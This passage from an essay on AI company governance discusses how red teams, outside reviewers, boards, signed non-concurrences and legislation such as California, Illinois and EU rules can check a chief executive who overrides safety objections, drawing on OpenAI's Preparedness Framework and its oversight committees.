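Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. If 200 employees can see all the evidence and 5% of them have serious doubts, the company has ten possible critics, which is enough for a red team of four. But they may all overlook the same things because the company hired them for similar skills and beliefs. Outsiders can help if they work on site, where the company can supervise them and limit what they take away. Charnock and colleagues also suggest contractual cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets.

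Reviewers can offer some useful criticism without confidential information. The DeepMind reviewers had very little contact with the company and worked mainly from published material, but still found weaknesses in its reasoning. However, they could not see any hazard analysis behind the safety case, or learn which teams would use the model and for what. Publishing a safety case is therefore an easy way to get its logic checked, but checking the underlying data requires insiders, or outsiders who have been given access.

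The hardest objection to answer is that a determined chief executive can override all of these remedies. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members and can decide without it. The company said in August 2026 that it would update the framework.

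A chief executive may also be able to close a team of critics. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. A company could avoid this kind of uncertainty by requiring the board's consent before anyone closes or merges such a team.

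OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the chief executive. As a condition of letting OpenAI restructure in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also required that its Safety and Security Committee have the power to halt releases. The group Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to use this power well. The committee's members are part-time, the group found no public evidence of dedicated staff, and by September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. The group opposed the restructuring, but its criticisms are sensible. Board members who get all their information from the chief executive will usually agree with the chief executive, so the outside reviewer and the auditors should report to the board directly.

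No procedure can restrain a chief executive who also controls the board. But a rule can make it visible when the chief executive overrides the engineers' objection, by requiring a signed explanation with the objection attached. This is a modest safeguard, but some executives will hesitate to sign such a document.

### What a company can do without a law

The chief executive of the invented company could introduce the premortem, the poll, the red team and written non-concurrence this week and abolish them as easily next year. The board could make them harder to abolish by requiring its approval for any change and insisting on seeing unresolved objections before a release. It would also have to appoint the auditors and protect them from dismissal by the people they audit.

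Outside reviewers need a contract that covers several releases, so the company can't drop them after one unwelcome report. A company can also make some of its own promises legally binding. In California, a large developer can be penalized for breaking its published safety framework, so it could promise in that framework not to release a model until it has answered every non-concurrence. Few companies are likely to volunteer for this, but a board that wanted to restrain future chief executives might find it attractive.

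Only a law can make an unwilling company admit a reviewer it did not choose, or stop a release that both the executives and the board want. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have a third party audit their compliance with the bill's rules on safety frameworks each year, but the developer hires the auditor. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must assign responsibility for checking how they manage serious risks and report the results to their boards, but they choose who does the checking.

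In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed what the country's approach lacks, including legal powers to access models, independent verification of safety claims, safety evidence before release and a power to stop. OpenAI has said it supports two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

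Outside review is better suited to legislation than the other remedies are. A legislature could require every AI company to hold premortems, but an inspector could check only that the meetings took place and would have no good way to tell whether people had been candid.
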